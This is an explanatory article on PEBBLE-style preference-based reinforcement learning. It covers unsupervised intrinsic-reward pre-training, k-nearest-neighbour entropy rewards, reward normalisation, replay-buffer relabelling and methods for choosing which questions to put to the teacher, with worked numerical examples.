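# Intrinsic-Reward Pre-training Before Learning Rewards from Noisy Preferences

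## What problem does pre-training solve when rewards are learned from preferences?

Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a simulated robot or a game-playing program, when nobody has written down a numerical measure of success. A teacher compares short clips of the agent's behaviour in pairs and picks the better one each time. A neural network called the reward model learns from those choices to score any behaviour, and the agent trains to earn a high score. The teacher may be a person, a scripted program that uses the task's true reward, or a vision-language model (a neural network that takes in images and text).

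Each comparison takes the teacher time, and an agent that has learned nothing yet produces clips that are not very useful to compare. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore splits training into two phases. In the first, called unsupervised pre-training, the agent explores alone for an intrinsic reward that it computes from its own experience. The teacher starts comparing clips only in the second phase.

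### Agents, returns and the replay buffer

At each step, an agent receives the state of its environment (for a walking robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints) and chooses an action (how hard to drive each motor). It chooses according to its policy, which in the methods here is a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment then returns a reward (a single number) and the next state. A transition is the record of one step (state, action, reward, next state).

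The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview of the field, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The agent therefore gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner. A second network, the Q-network, estimates the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and then following the policy.

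An on-policy algorithm updates the policy only with data that the current policy has just produced. It collects a fixed number of steps in a temporary store, which *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls a rollout buffer, and collects new steps for the next update. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from transitions produced by earlier versions of the policy, which it keeps in a replay buffer and samples repeatedly. The buffer eventually holds data from many policies, as *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, and because the agent reuses this data, it needs fewer interactions with the environment.

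PEBBLE and the methods built on it use an off-policy algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC), which first appeared in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018). The "actor" is the policy and the "critic" is the Q-network. For each transition that SAC samples from the replay buffer, it computes a target for the critic:

r + γ (Q(s′, a′) − α log π(a′ | s′))

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is an action that the current policy π would pick there, and the temperature α sets how much the algorithm values randomness in the choice of action. SAC adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference between its estimate and this target. It then adjusts the actor towards actions that the critic rates highly, while the α term keeps the actor from settling on one action too early. Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, argue for this design mainly on grounds of data: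 common on-policy algorithms need new samples for nearly every update, which becomes very expensive on hard tasks. (The randomness that SAC rewards concerns actions. The exploration phase of PEBBLE rewards something else, a wide spread of visited states, which researchers call state entropy.)

SAC reads the r in that target from the replay buffer, so the target is correct only if rewards recorded long ago are still accurate. If a reward model supplies r, and the model changes whenever the teacher answers more questions, the old rewards in the buffer become outdated.

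### Learning a reward from comparisons

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) sets out the framework that PEBBLE later modified, in which three processes run in parallel. The policy acts in the environment and trains to maximise the reward model's outputs. A program picks pairs of segments from the resulting behaviour and shows them to the teacher. Each segment is a run of consecutive states and actions that plays as a clip of one to two seconds. The reward model trains on all the teacher's answers collected so far.

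For each pair of segments, A and B, the teacher can prefer one, call them equal, or decline to compare them. The program stores a preference label of (1, 0) if the teacher prefers A, (0, 1) if the teacher prefers B, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. It discards pairs the teacher declines to compare.

The reward model must assign a number to every state and action, although the teacher never supplies one. The link is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write S(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over segment A, and S(B) likewise. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A is

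P(A over B) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B))

Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the predicted probabilities agree with the label (y(A), y(B)):

loss = − y(A) log P(A over B) − y(B) log P(B over A)

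Suppose the model's rewards sum to 3 over segment A and to 2 over segment B. Then P(A over B) = e³ / (e³ + e²) = 0.731. If the teacher labels A as better, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the teacher labels B as better, perhaps by pressing the wrong key, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313. The second loss is higher by exactly 1, the difference between the two sums. So the higher the probability the model gives to a ranking, the more a contrary label affects training, whether that label is a mistake or a justified correction. If the teacher labels the pair a tie, the loss is 0.813, and training would reduce it towards its minimum of 0.693 by bringing the two sums closer together.

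Preference labels don't fully determine the reward. When two segments have the same length, adding a constant to every reward changes both sums equally, so no label can fix the zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalise the outputs before the policy uses them. Labels also don't record how much better the preferred segment is. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) points out that a reward of 10 against 11 yields the same label as 10 against 100. The model can learn that the second gap is larger only if it happens to see comparisons that link the segments through rewards in between.

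Using this framework, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on eight simulated robotics tasks after 700 labels from a human. They also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which no ready-made reward existed, with 900 queries in under an hour. But they chose on-policy algorithms, because those cope better with a reward that keeps changing, so their method needed the large amounts of data that Haarnoja and colleagues describe.

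### Why the first answers teach little

The framework is circular at the start. A good policy needs a good reward model, which needs informative comparisons, but only a reasonably good policy produces behaviour worth comparing. The policy network starts with random parameters. According to Lee and colleagues, a random policy reaches few of the possible states, and its behaviour is incoherent and therefore hard for the teacher to judge.

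Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to expect many ties in the pendulum-balancing task because the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" cases because it had left the screen. A tie between two failures trains the reward model to give both the same score, which is correct but doesn't show what success looks like. A "can't tell" adds no information. Christiano and colleagues note that ties are useful so long as they are not too common. With a random policy they may well be too common, at least on tasks where reward is rare. Ibarz and colleagues found a high share of tied pairs in Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, two Atari games in which the player seldom scores.

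Wasted questions matter because people convey information slowly through preferences. Ibarz and colleagues estimate that a person conveys only a few hundred bits an hour, assuming 750 labels an hour. A plain choice between two clips carries at most one bit.

The designer also cannot postpone the questions until the agent has improved, because without labels the agent has nothing to improve towards. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robotics comparisons from an untrained policy, or 175 of a budget of 700. In the Atari experiments, they collected 500 of 5,500 comparisons this way and trained the reward model on them before the policy began to learn. They did this to lower the risk that the policy would pick up permanent bad habits from an untrained reward model.

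The reward model also generalizes poorly from these early labels. In one experiment, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the beginning of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward, because the agent later reached states unlike those in the labelled clips. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not try to score, and the rallies became very long.

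Trying to lead the agent out of its random start by favouring clips in which it seems to be exploring can backfire. Ibarz and colleagues saw their annotators do this, and the reward model developed what they call "reward pits", which trapped the agent in repetitive and fruitless behaviour.

On the robotics tasks of Christiano and colleagues, the poor start evidently increased the number of labels needed but did not prevent learning, since the agents began from random clips and still did nearly as well as agents with the true reward. The results look worse on Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues report that the agent made no progress from preferences alone in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even with a full budget of 6,800 labels. Uninformative questions cannot be the only cause, because those two games are notoriously hard to explore even for an agent that sees the true score, and the agent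 would have failed to find the rewarding states anyway. Both problems arise because the agent visits too little of the environment.

### Expert demonstrations as the earlier remedy

Ibarz and colleagues dealt with this by giving the agent demonstrations. An expert game tester recorded three to nine episodes of each of nine Atari games. The agent first learned to imitate these recordings, then played, and the annotator compared clips of its play. Christiano and colleagues had used clips of a random agent at this stage. The reward model was first trained after 500 of these comparisons, and then the usual cycle of playing, labelling and fitting began. In some runs the program also generated labels without human labelling, by pairing a clip of the agent with a clip of the expert and marking the expert's as better.

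Demonstrations helped greatly in four of the nine games, the two above plus Hero and Q*bert. In Q*bert, the agent did better with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Across the experiments, demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. In most runs, a scripted teacher that used the true game score replaced the human annotator. This makes the comparison between set-ups clean but leaves out most kinds of human error.

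Demonstrations require someone who can do the task well, whereas judging clips only requires recognising a good result. When the expert played poorly, the demonstrations held the agent back. In Enduro, a driving game, the expert averaged 641 points. Agents that learned from preferences alone reached about 1,600, while agents that also had the demonstrations and the automatic labels reached about 1,200. Christiano and colleagues also observe that a person cannot easily demonstrate movement for a robot with many joints and an unfamiliar body.

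Lee and colleagues reject demonstrations as too expensive. That objection seems overstated for Atari, where Ibarz and colleagues got significant improvements from a fifth of their recorded demonstrations, typically a single episode per game. The objection is stronger for the walking robots and robot arms on which Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE.

The agent in the Atari study, three years before PEBBLE, was also an off-policy learner with a replay buffer. The buffer stored no rewards. The program used the current reward model to compute them each time it drew a batch, so they were never stale.

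### The two-phase procedure

Like the Atari study, PEBBLE has a preparatory phase before the first question to the teacher. In this phase the agent explores instead of imitating demonstrations, so no one has to provide them, but the agent begins the second phase with no information about the task. A demonstration of Montezuma's Revenge shows the agent where the points are. An agent that seeks unfamiliar states may not reach them, and Lee and colleagues did not run PEBBLE on such games. Exploration can, however, give the teacher a wider range of behaviour to choose from.

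The trained policy and the filled replay buffer carry over from the first phase to the second, though the buffer is useful only to an off-policy learner. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for preference-based methods, gives a general version of the procedure that also allows on-policy learners. For on-policy learners, this version empties the buffer after every round of training.

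With SAC as the learner, the procedure runs as follows.

1. **Explore on intrinsic reward.** The policy starts out random and the replay buffer empty. The agent acts, and receives a larger intrinsic reward the farther its current state lies from its neighbours among the states in the buffer. SAC trains the policy and the Q-network on these rewards. In PEBBLE this phase lasts 10,000 steps.
2. **Query the teacher.** The program draws many candidate pairs of segments from the agent's experience and shows the teacher a selection. PEBBLE normally selects the pairs whose predicted preference is closest to even odds. Random selection is an alternative, as is choosing pairs on which several reward models disagree. At the first session the reward model knows nothing, so its uncertainty is a poor guide, and the variety of the questions depends on how well the agent has explored.
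3. **Fit the reward model.** The reward model trains on all stored labels by reducing the cross-entropy loss. PEBBLE uses an ensemble of three networks for stability.
4. **Relabel.** The program replaces every reward in the replay buffer, including the intrinsic rewards from step 1, with the current reward model's output.
5. **Train the policy.** The agent acts again, the reward model scores each new transition, and SAC trains on samples from the whole buffer.
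6. **Repeat.** At regular intervals the program returns to step 2, until it has used up the feedback budget, the total number of labels it may request. On a simulated two-legged walker with a budget of 1,400, PEBBLE asks 140 questions every 20,000 steps, which makes ten sessions.

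## How is the intrinsic reward computed and normalised?

During the exploration phase, the agent earns more reward the farther it gets from the states already in the replay buffer. Lee and colleagues derive this rule from state entropy, the measure of how widely the visited states are spread. If p(s) is the probability density of the states that the agent visits, their differential entropy is

H(s) = −E[log p(s)]

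where E stands for the average over visited states and log is the natural logarithm. Entropy is high when the density is low wherever the agent goes, which means that its visits are thinly spread. Suppose a state has only one coordinate and the visits fall evenly over an interval of length L. The density is then 1/L and the entropy is log L, so doubling the interval adds log 2, or 0.69.

### From entropy to a distance

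For a learning agent, p(s) is unknown and hard to model when states have many coordinates. Lee and colleagues use a k-nearest-neighbour estimator from the statistics literature, which needs no model of p(s) and instead measures how close each visited state is to its neighbours.

Take N visited states with q coordinates each. Around a state sᵢ, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour, at distance Rᵢ. The volume of the ball is

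Vᵢ = π^(q/2) Rᵢ^q / Γ(q/2 + 1)

where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. The ball contains about k of the N states, so the density around sᵢ is roughly k / (N Vᵢ). Putting this into the definition of entropy and averaging over all the states gives

Ĥ = (1/N) Σ log(N Vᵢ / k) + C(k)

The term C(k) corrects a bias in the estimate and depends on k alone. It is 0.58 for k = 1 and 0.10 for k = 5. The logarithm then splits into a sum:

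log(N Vᵢ / k) = q log Rᵢ + log N − log k + (q/2) log π − log Γ(q/2 + 1)

Only the first term differs from one state to another. The rest depend on N, k and q, so Lee and colleagues drop them together with C(k). They also drop the factor q, which is positive and the same for every state. This leaves the average of log Rᵢ, and the reward for a state is its own contribution to that average:

r_int(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖

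where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest neighbour of s. Lee and colleagues write that the entropy estimate is proportional to the average of log Rᵢ. That is slightly loose, since the terms they drop are added rather than multiplied. For a fixed number of states, dropping them doesn't change which set of states counts as more spread out, but it does change the size of the reward.

A larger k makes the reward less sensitive to one chance neighbour. For example, suppose an agent has visited five states on a line, at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 2.0. With k = 1, each of the first four has a neighbour 0.1 away, so its reward is log 0.1 = −2.30, while the reward for the isolated state is log 1.7 = 0.53. If the agent then returns to almost the same place, at 2.01, the reward there is log 0.01 = −4.61, which is lower than in the crowded region even though the agent has visited the area only once before. With k =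 2, the reward at 2.01 is 0.54, because the second neighbour is 1.71 away.

The estimator assumes that the N states are independent draws from one distribution, which the states in a replay buffer are not. Consecutive states lie close together, so a state's nearest neighbour will often be the one just before or after it on the same path, and the distance between them partly measures how fast the agent is moving. The distance also depends on the choice of coordinates. PEBBLE measures it between state vectors, so joint speeds dominate if they vary over a wider numerical range than joint angles. Both effects probably increase the reward for vigorous movement, which may help a robot that will later have to walk but has little to do with entropy.

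The buffer also holds states from every earlier version of the policy, so the estimate describes the agent's whole history rather than its current behaviour. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) proposes a different off-policy algorithm that works directly with a policy's stationary distribution, the long-run share of time it spends in each state. Measuring the agent's history may suit PEBBLE better, because PEBBLE draws the first clips it shows the teacher from past experience.

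### The exploration algorithm

PEBBLE's exploration algorithm, which Lee and colleagues call EXPLORE, wraps this reward in an ordinary SAC training loop.

1. **Initialise.** The Q-network and the policy start with random parameters, and the replay buffer is empty.
2. **Act.** At each step the agent samples an action from its current policy, and the environment returns the next state.
3. **Score the state.** The program measures the distance from the current state to every state in the buffer, finds the k-th smallest and takes its logarithm. It divides the result by a running estimate of the standard deviation of these rewards.
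4. **Store.** The transition goes into the buffer with this intrinsic reward.
5. **Train.** The program draws a random minibatch of transitions, and SAC updates the Q-network and the policy with the intrinsic reward as r. A minibatch holds 1,024 transitions on the locomotion tasks, which come from the DeepMind Control Suite, and 512 on the robot-arm tasks, which come from Meta-world.
6. **Return.** After the set number of steps, the algorithm passes on the buffer and the policy.

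The reward in step 3 is assigned to the state in which the agent acts, so it doesn't depend on the action chosen there. The action instead affects the other part of SAC's target, the discounted value of the next state. This lets the policy learn to cross familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones.

The published pseudocode calculates each intrinsic reward once and stores it. A state that was far from other states at step 500 may have many close neighbours by step 5,000, but its stored reward is still high, so the policy trains partly on outdated measures of novelty. Recalculating the reward whenever a transition enters a minibatch would fix this.

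PEBBLE explores for only 10,000 steps, or about ten episodes on the locomotion tasks. Lee and colleagues include these steps in all their learning curves, so PEBBLE gets no uncounted experience in comparisons with other methods. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), which modifies PEBBLE for teachers who make mistakes, uses 9,000 steps on five of its six tasks and 2,000 on Cheetah, where a simulated two-legged robot learns to run.

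A short phase also limits the computation needed to search for neighbours. If each new state must be compared with all earlier ones, 10,000 steps require about 50 million distance calculations, while 5 million steps would require about 12.5 trillion.

### Where the reward came from

PEBBLE takes the idea of treating each transition as a point, and using its distance to its neighbours as a reward, from *Behavior From the Void* (Liu and Abbeel, 2021). That paper's method, active pre-training (APT), was designed for agents that see images, and one of the experiments pre-trains for five million steps. Distances between raw images mean little, since a small shift of the camera changes nearly every pixel. APT therefore passes each image through an encoder, a network that compresses it to 15 numbers, and measures distances between these compressed versions.

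The encoder learns by contrastive learning. The program makes two altered copies of an image by shifting it slightly and changing its colours, and trains the encoder to place the two copies closer to each other than to copies of other images. The reward is

r = log(c + (1/k) Σ ‖z − z⁽ʲ⁾‖^n)

where z is the encoded state, the sum runs over its k nearest neighbours z⁽ʲ⁾, and n is the number of coordinates in z. Liu and Abbeel average over all k neighbours because they found this more stable than using the k-th alone. *APS* (2021), which builds on APT, likewise reports that averaging helps in practice. The constant c, which is 1 in all of Liu and Abbeel's experiments, prevents the logarithm from falling towards minus infinity when a state coincides with its neighbours. With c = 1, the reward is never negative.

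The exponent n makes this reward behave quite differently from PEBBLE's. With 15 coordinates and all the neighbours at distance 0.5, the formula gives log(1 + 0.5¹⁵), or about 0.00003. At distance 2 it gives 10.4. So the agent gets almost no reward for small differences and a large one once its neighbours are more than one unit away. In PEBBLE, which has neither the exponent nor the constant, increasing the distance from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the reward by the same amount as increasing it from 1 to 2.

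APT recalculates the rewards for every minibatch, which avoids the outdated values in PEBBLE's pseudocode.

Seo, Chen and colleagues (2021) simplified the treatment of images further with Random Encoders for Efficient Exploration (RE3), in which the encoder is a convolutional network (a kind commonly used for images) with random parameters that never change. They found that distances between its outputs give a stable estimate of entropy with less computation, since there is no encoder to train. Fixing the encoder also helps because the distance between two images stays the same throughout training, so the reward changes only because of new neighbours. The version of RE3 in Ray, an open-source software library, searches for neighbours only within the current batch. A state can therefore look new because similar states are missing from the batch, even if the agent has visited them many times.

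PEBBLE's locomotion and robot-arm agents receive short vectors of numbers and need no encoder.

### Other rewards for exploration

State entropy is one of several intrinsic rewards in use. Lee and colleagues list three other kinds.

With a prediction-error reward, a network learns to predict some feature of what the agent will observe, often the next state. The agent receives more reward where the prediction is worse, so the reward shrinks in places the network has learned to predict. With a count-based reward, the agent receives more reward in states it has seldom visited. When states are continuous, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, so researchers typically replace the counts with a density estimate.

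Liu and Abbeel tested a count-based reward on control tasks with image input. After five million steps of pre-training, the agent learned its tasks no better than one that started from scratch. They suspect that image density is too hard to estimate. This explanation is reasonable, so the result is not a strong reason to reject counts for PEBBLE, whose states are much smaller.

Skill-discovery methods instead give the policy a label z, drawn at random, and train it to behave differently for each label. They maximise the mutual information between labels and states:

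I(s; z) = H(z) − H(z | s)

This quantity is large when an observer could tell from the state which label the agent had received. Because the labels come from a fixed distribution, H(z) is constant, and training only has to make the labels easy to recognise. Liu and Abbeel object that this objective doesn't make the agent explore. An agent could, for example, make ten labels recognisable by holding ten slightly different poses near its starting position. The same quantity also equals H(s) − H(s | z), which includes state entropy, but they argue that methods based on this form still reward known states more than new ones.

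*APS* argues that a policy trained purely to maximise entropy adapts inefficiently once a task's reward becomes available, because it has no label that distinguishes one behaviour from another. This matters more for reusing the policy than for collecting varied clips for a teacher, and PEBBLE needs both the policy and the clips. Lee and colleagues did not compare state entropy with the other rewards, so their results support having an exploration phase but not the choice of state entropy.

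### Why the scale of the reward matters

Multiplying every reward by ten changes training, even though the same behaviour still earns the most reward. SAC gives a bonus for random actions, weighted by α, which starts at 0.1 in PEBBLE. If rewards grow tenfold and α does not, the bonus counts for a tenth as much relative to the reward, and the policy becomes less random. The Q-network must also fit values ten times as large at the same learning rate.

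Adding a constant c to every reward matters in another way. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, which both PEBBLE and RIME use, the shift accumulates over all future steps:

c + 0.99c + 0.99²c + … = c / (1 − 0.99) = 100c

So raising each reward by 0.1 raises every expected return by 10. If all episodes have the same length, the ranking of behaviours stays the same, but the Q-network must still learn the shift. If the agent can end an episode early, the added constant may also determine its behaviour, since negative rewards encourage it to stop and positive ones encourage it to continue.

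PEBBLE's rule divides the raw reward r by the running standard deviation σ and leaves the average where it is:

r / σ

Cheng and colleagues also subtract the mean m, divide by three standard deviations and clip the result:

clip((r − m) / (3σ), −1 + δ, 1 − δ)

Clipping replaces any value outside the two limits with the nearer limit. Because δ is 0.00000001, the result always lies strictly between −1 and 1. For a raw reward of −0.2, a mean of −1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, PEBBLE's rule gives −0.2 / 0.5 = −0.4, and RIME's gives (−0.2 + 1.0) / 1.5 = 0.53. With the same mean and standard deviation, other raw rewards give the following results.

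| Raw reward | PEBBLE's rule | RIME's rule |
|---|---|---|
| −3.0 | −6.0 | −1.00 (−1.33 before clipping) |
| −1.0 (the mean) | −2.0 | 0.00 |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.00 (1.20 before clipping) |

Under PEBBLE's rule, the state with a raw reward of −0.2 gets a negative reward even though it is more novel than average, but its reward is still 1.6 higher than the average state's. Under RIME's rule, the difference is only 0.53, a third as large, so with the same α the bonus for random actions has three times as much weight relative to that difference.

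Because the raw reward is the logarithm of a distance, leaving out the mean subtraction makes PEBBLE's reward depend on the units of the states. Recording the same states in centimetres instead of metres multiplies every distance by 100 and adds log 100 = 4.61 to every raw reward, but leaves the standard deviation at 0.5. PEBBLE's reward for the state in the example rises from −0.4 to 8.8. RIME's stays at 0.53 because the mean rises by the same amount as the raw reward.

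Liu and Abbeel use a third rule, which divides the reward by a running mean. This works for APT, whose rewards are never negative, but would fail for PEBBLE's, which can be. Dividing by a mean of −1.0 would turn −0.2 into 0.2 and 0.8 into −0.8, so the agent would receive more reward for staying in familiar places.

Clipping gives the same reward to all states whose raw reward is more than three standard deviations above the mean, so the agent loses any incentive to prefer the most remote of them. It also limits the penalty for a near-duplicate, whose raw reward can be extremely negative because the logarithm falls without limit as the distance approaches zero. Extreme values are therefore more likely at the lower end than at the upper end.

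### Matching the scale of the learned reward

RIME limits the range of the intrinsic reward because of the reward model that takes over in the second phase. In both PEBBLE and RIME, that network's last operation is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), whose output always lies between −1 and 1. RIME also trains the reward model to predict intrinsic rewards during exploration, so those rewards must lie within the same range. They must also stop short of −1 and 1, because tanh reaches 1 only for an infinitely large input, whereas it reaches 1 − δ at an input of about 9.6.

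The tanh also limits how large a return can be. If no reward exceeds 1 in size, no discounted return exceeds

1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100

in size, leaving out SAC's bonus for random actions. RIME's intrinsic rewards obey the same limit, so the returns in both phases lie between −100 and 100. PEBBLE's may not. In the example above, the average reward after division is −2.0, which would give an average return of about −200 if the agent continued indefinitely. A Q-network that had fully learned this value would be far outside the range of any return in the second phase. Ten thousand steps are probably too few for the network to get that far, and PEBBLE's exploration algorithm does not pass on the Q-network anyway.

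The preference labels would not correct a shift of this kind in the learned reward, because they do not determine its zero point when the segments have equal length. PEBBLE's segments have 50 steps on the locomotion tasks. If the rewards sum to 3 over segment A and 2 over segment B, adding 0.1 to the reward at each step makes the sums 8 and 7. The predicted probability that the teacher prefers A remains 0.731, so the loss is unchanged whichever label the teacher gives, but the returns all rise by 10. With segments of different lengths, the constant would not cancel, and the labels would contain some information about it.

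Multiplying the rewards does change the prediction. If the sums double to 6 and 4, the probability rises to 0.881. But if a scripted teacher never contradicts itself, a model can always fit the teacher's labels a little better by enlarging the gaps between the sums, so the labels put no upper limit on the scale of the rewards. The tanh limits the scale, and it also restricts the additive constant to a range without determining its exact value.

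Christiano and colleagues shifted the learned reward to a mean of zero, which settles the additive constant by convention, and scaled it to a fixed standard deviation of 1 on the robotics tasks and 0.05 on the Atari games. They chose 0.05 to keep the training settings that suited the games' true rewards, and they note that adjusting the learning rates and the bonus for random actions would have had the same effect. They also normalised each reward model in their ensemble separately before averaging, so that a model with unusually large outputs would not dominate the average.

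In the same experiments, they removed early endings from the tasks because an ending can reveal what the task is. On the robotics tasks, for example, an episode normally stops when the robot falls over. They replaced the ending with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from the preferences. Removing early endings also prevented the arbitrary zero point of the learned reward from determining whether a long episode is better than a short one.

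The preference-learning experiments described here do not show how much any of these rules contributes to performance. Christiano and colleagues removed several parts of their method one at a time, including the ensemble and the choice of informative questions, but never the normalisation. Lee and colleagues varied relabelling, pre-training, the selection of questions and the length of segments. Their public code for B-Pref has separate scripts for SAC with and without unsupervised pre-training, but comparing the two cannot isolate the effect of how the intrinsic reward is scaled.

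Cheng and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of normalisation when they test RIME's warm start, the step in which the reward model learns to predict intrinsic rewards. Their runs without any of RIME's additions have the same scores as their ordinary PEBBLE runs. Adding the warm start to PEBBLE therefore introduces RIME's normalisation, the training of the reward model and the reuse of the Q-network together, and any of them could cause a gain. Separating their effects would require running PEBBLE with only RIME's normalisation added.

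## How is the replay buffer used once preferences arrive?

PEBBLE finishes exploration with a policy and a replay buffer of about 10,000 transitions, each with an intrinsic reward. During exploration, the program uses the earlier states in the buffer to measure nearest-neighbour distances. SAC trains on data from the buffer in both phases. Once the teacher is available, the program also takes segments from the buffer for the teacher to compare. Whenever the reward model changes, the program relabels the buffer, changing the reward in each transition but leaving the state, action and next state as they were.

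Preference labels go into a separate, much smaller dataset. Each record holds two segments and the teacher's answer, but no reward. With a budget of 1,400 labels, this dataset never exceeds 1,400 records, while the replay buffer grows by one transition at every step. A record stays valid when the reward model changes, because the teacher's answer about two fixed segments doesn't depend on the model. The rewards in the buffer are outputs of the reward model, so they are out of date as soon as it changes.

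*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a third store in B-Pref's public code, which many later methods build on. This store is a copy of the replay buffer without the rewards, and the program draws the segments shown to the teacher from it. In the paper's PEBBLE runs, it keeps only the latest 100 full episodes.

### Why changing rewards upset an off-policy learner

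Suppose a robot leans forward in almost the same way at steps 12,000, 32,000 and 52,000, and the reward models at those steps give the movement 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3. The buffer then holds three nearly identical transitions with different rewards, although nothing in the environment has changed. SAC fits the Q-network by least squares, which averages the differences as if they were random noise. The fit settles near the average reward of 0.13, which none of the three models gave, and this average drifts as new transitions come in. Lee and colleagues say such outdated rewards are why off-policy learning becomes unstable when the reward is non-stationary, meaning it changes during training.

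An on-policy learner avoids the problem by discarding old data, but it then needs much more experience. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts the PEBBLE design to several teachers who want different things. When an on-policy algorithm replaced SAC, the agents learned far more slowly over the same number of steps.

Relabelling keeps the old data and corrects its rewards. The reward model takes only a state and an action as input, and the buffer stores both, so the agent doesn't have to repeat anything and the teacher doesn't have to answer again. Relabelling also takes less computation than computing rewards each time the agent draws a batch, as Ibarz and colleagues did. If SAC trains once per step on 1,024 transitions, computing rewards for every batch takes about 20 million evaluations over the 20,000 steps between two sessions with the teacher, while relabelling a buffer of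 400,000 transitions once takes 400,000.

The table tracks one invented transition, in which a two-legged robot lurches forward at step 4,000 and is about to fall. Its distance to its k-th neighbour is 2.5 and the running standard deviation is 0.5, so its intrinsic reward is (log 2.5) / 0.5 = 1.83. The last column fixes the next state's value at 5 to isolate the effect of the reward, so the next state contributes 0.99 × 5 = 4.95 to SAC's target.

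| Step | What happens | Reward in the buffer | SAC's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | The agent explores and reaches an unfamiliar state | 1.83 | 6.78 |
| 10,000 | The teacher prefers clips with forward movement to clips of lying still | 0.30 | 5.25 |
| 30,000 | The agent can now take a few steps, and the teacher prefers upright walking to lurching | −0.45 | 4.50 |

Without relabelling, the reward would stay at 1.83, above the learned reward's limit of 1, which the tanh sets. SAC would keep training the policy to lurch because lurching was new at step 4,000.

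Relabelling doesn't correct the Q-network directly. In practice the value of 5 would itself come from earlier rewards, and SAC needs many updates to revise it. (In the second phase, PEBBLE keeps the same Q-network through all changes of the reward model.)

### The benefit and the risk of relabelling

Lee and colleagues tested relabelling on Quadruped-walk, in which a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, with 1,400 queries and ten runs. Adding relabelling improved performance significantly, and then adding pre-training, PEBBLE's other main part, improved it further. This supports relabelling, but only on one fairly hard task.

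Adikari and colleagues found a smaller effect, with removing relabelling causing only a modest drop over five runs on a version of Cheetah with two conflicting teachers. One possible reason is that their program draws every question from exploration-phase data. The reward model then keeps training on the same kind of clip, so its outputs may change less between sessions and old rewards may be less wrong. They did not test this explanation.

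Relabelling risks copying any error in the reward model into all past experience at once. Suppose that, after a few misleading labels, the model gives a high reward for lying on the back and kicking. Relabelling gives that high reward to every similar transition since the start of exploration, so SAC can learn to kick from thousands of them before the agent tries it again. Without relabelling, the error would affect only transitions that the agent collects from then on.

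Such errors can occur even when every label is correct. In Hu and colleagues' Walker runs, the first session has ten questions, each with two 50-step segments, so the teacher sees at most 1,000 of the 9,000 exploration steps. At least eight-ninths of the first learned rewards are therefore for steps the teacher has never seen, and the accuracy of those rewards depends on how well the reward model generalises.

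A correction spreads just as fast, since the next relabelling overwrites every reward. But by then SAC has trained on the wrong rewards for thousands of updates, and if a wrong label caused the error, that label is still in the preference dataset when the next reward model trains.

### How the program chooses its questions

The best question is the one whose answer would most improve the agent. Lee and colleagues note that nobody can compute that improvement, because doing so requires averaging over everything the agent might do after the update. They compare three practical schemes for choosing questions: uniform (random), disagreement and entropy sampling.

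For disagreement and entropy sampling, the program draws a large random batch of pairs and keeps those on which the reward model is most uncertain. Disagreement sampling measures uncertainty by the variance of the predicted preferences across an ensemble of reward models. Entropy sampling measures it by the entropy of a predicted preference P:

H(P) = −P log P − (1 − P) log(1 − P)

This is 0.693 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.325 for a prediction of 0.9.

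The two measures can rank pairs differently. Suppose three networks all predict 0.5 for one pair, but predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another. The variance is 0 for the first pair and 0.107 for the second, so disagreement sampling selects the second. Entropy computed only from the network that predicts 0.5 both times is the same for both pairs, even though the networks may agree on 0.5 for the first pair because its two clips are equally good.

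Both uncertainty schemes beat uniform sampling on Quadruped-walk but did no better than it on Walker and Cheetah. Lee and colleagues found that the choice of scheme made little difference on two relatively simple robot-arm tasks, Drawer Close and Window Open, but that the uncertainty schemes generally did better on the other robot-arm tasks.

For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues compared six sampling schemes on Quadruped over ten runs. Besides the three above, they tried coverage sampling, which spreads the chosen pairs as evenly as possible over the candidates, and two hybrids that filter first by uncertainty and then by coverage. Disagreement and entropy sampling did best. Coverage sampling did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to compute. So selecting for more variety among the clips, which the exploration phase is supposed to provide, did not help.

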